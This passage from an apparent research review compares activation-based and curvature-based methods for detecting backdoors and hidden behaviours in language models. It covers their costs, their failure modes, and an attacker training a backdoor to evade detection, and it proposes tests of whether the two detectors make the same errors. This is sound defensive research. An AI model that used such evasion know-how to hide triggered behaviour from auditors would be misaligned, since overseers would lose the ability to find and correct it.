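In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviors. They also use individual neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons usually do less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but they require no training.

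### The two families side by side

| | Activation detectors | Curvature and sensitivity methods |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Contrasting prompts, a trusted set, or about 10,000 ordinary prompts | A trusted set or a chosen slice; influence functions also need the training data |
| Access needed | Activations; some methods also need the weights or a clean base model | Weights and usually gradients; some methods also need clean models |
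| Cost per input | About 0.1 seconds for a model with 2 billion weights | About 12 seconds for the same model with loss correlation |
| Use at runtime | Practical for every input | Practical for selected inputs or logs |
| Use in an audit | Finds some triggers, or prompts close to them, in language models | Finds some backdoors in classifiers and small text generators through large weight changes |
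| Largest model tested for detection | 14 billion weights for the scanner; Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 2 | 8 billion weights for loss correlation; 70 billion for weight noise, with weak results |
| Known failures | Hidden behavior without a distinct cluster of activations; unfamiliar inputs | Closed gates, dilution, noisy estimates; unfamiliar inputs |

Activation detectors are faster and simpler, but loss correlation scored higher in every language-model comparison that Keenan and colleagues reported. An attacker can also mask activation signals, although this may make the backdoor less reliable. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained their Harry Potter backdoor to evade their own method, it responded to fewer than half of the triggered prompts. They tested this on only one backdoor and consider the result preliminary.

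### When the families could complement each other

In the gated model, activations can reveal more than derivatives. If an input only partly resembles the trigger ($t = 0.4$), the gate stays closed and every derivative for the hidden branch is zero. But the gate's input rises from −1 to −0.2, and a detector that records this value can detect the change. This may be why questions about Harry Potter stood out even though they did not set off the backdoor.

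Loss correlation can be more informative when the trigger changes activations by an ordinary amount. Let $a = 5$ in the gated model, and let $x$ have a standard deviation of 1, so normal outputs have a standard deviation of 5. The trigger also adds 5 to the output. A Mahalanobis detector that reads only the output therefore measures an unremarkable shift of one standard deviation, while the losses of a clean and a triggered input at $x = 1$ have a correlation of only 0.14. This comparison depends on the choice of layers, because a detector that also read the gate would flag the trigger immediately.

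The two families also share information. Under the K-FAC approximation, the influence between two inputs $q$ and $j$ for one token in one layer splits into an activation factor and a gradient factor:

$$\nabla_q^\top G^{-1}\nabla_j \approx \big(a_q^\top A^{-1}a_j\big)\,\big(g_q^\top S^{-1}g_j\big).$$

If $q$ and $j$ are the same input, the activation factor is the squared Mahalanobis distance of that input's activations from zero instead of from the trusted average. Activation detectors already use this information. The gradient factor adds information about how the model's output depends on the layer, which can differ even when the activations look normal.

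An auditor could use the families in sequence, first ranking groups of prompts by activation matching, then measuring curvature on the top-ranked slices. These slices would be much more promising than random prompts because near variants of a trigger can have high curvature. No published study appears to have tried this.

### How far their errors overlap

Keenan and colleagues describe loss-based detection as a "decorrelated" signal that can complement activation detectors. The benefit depends on whether the detectors make different errors. Suppose each of two detectors catches 90% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. If their errors are independent, flagging every input that either one flags catches 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags about 2% of normal ones. If their errors are the same, the combination still catches 90%. AUROCs don't show whether the errors overlap,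 because they don't identify which inputs each detector misses.

The closest measurement comes from Johnston and colleagues, who correlated detectors' performance across tasks and layers. Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with another detector based on distances between activations and 0.99 with one that counts unfamiliar features from a sparse autoencoder, so trying several detectors of this kind adds little. Its correlation was only 0.60 with a detector that uses gradients to estimate how much each attention head affects the answer. The gradient-based detector did worse overall, but it sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal. Simply combining the two kinds of features did not improve performance.

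This suggests that sensitivity contains some information that activations lack, but the correlations show only whether two detectors perform poorly on the same tasks. Within one task, the detectors could still miss different inputs. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of which inputs loss correlation and an activation detector each miss.

Checking whether the two detectors miss the same inputs would require little more than the scores from a head-to-head test. A researcher would set both detectors to the same false-alarm rate and count the triggered inputs that both miss. If each misses 100 of 1,000, they would share about ten misses if their errors were independent and all 100 if their errors were identical. The test should include behaviors that activation detectors handle badly, such as the faulty sentiment rule, since a second detector could help most there.
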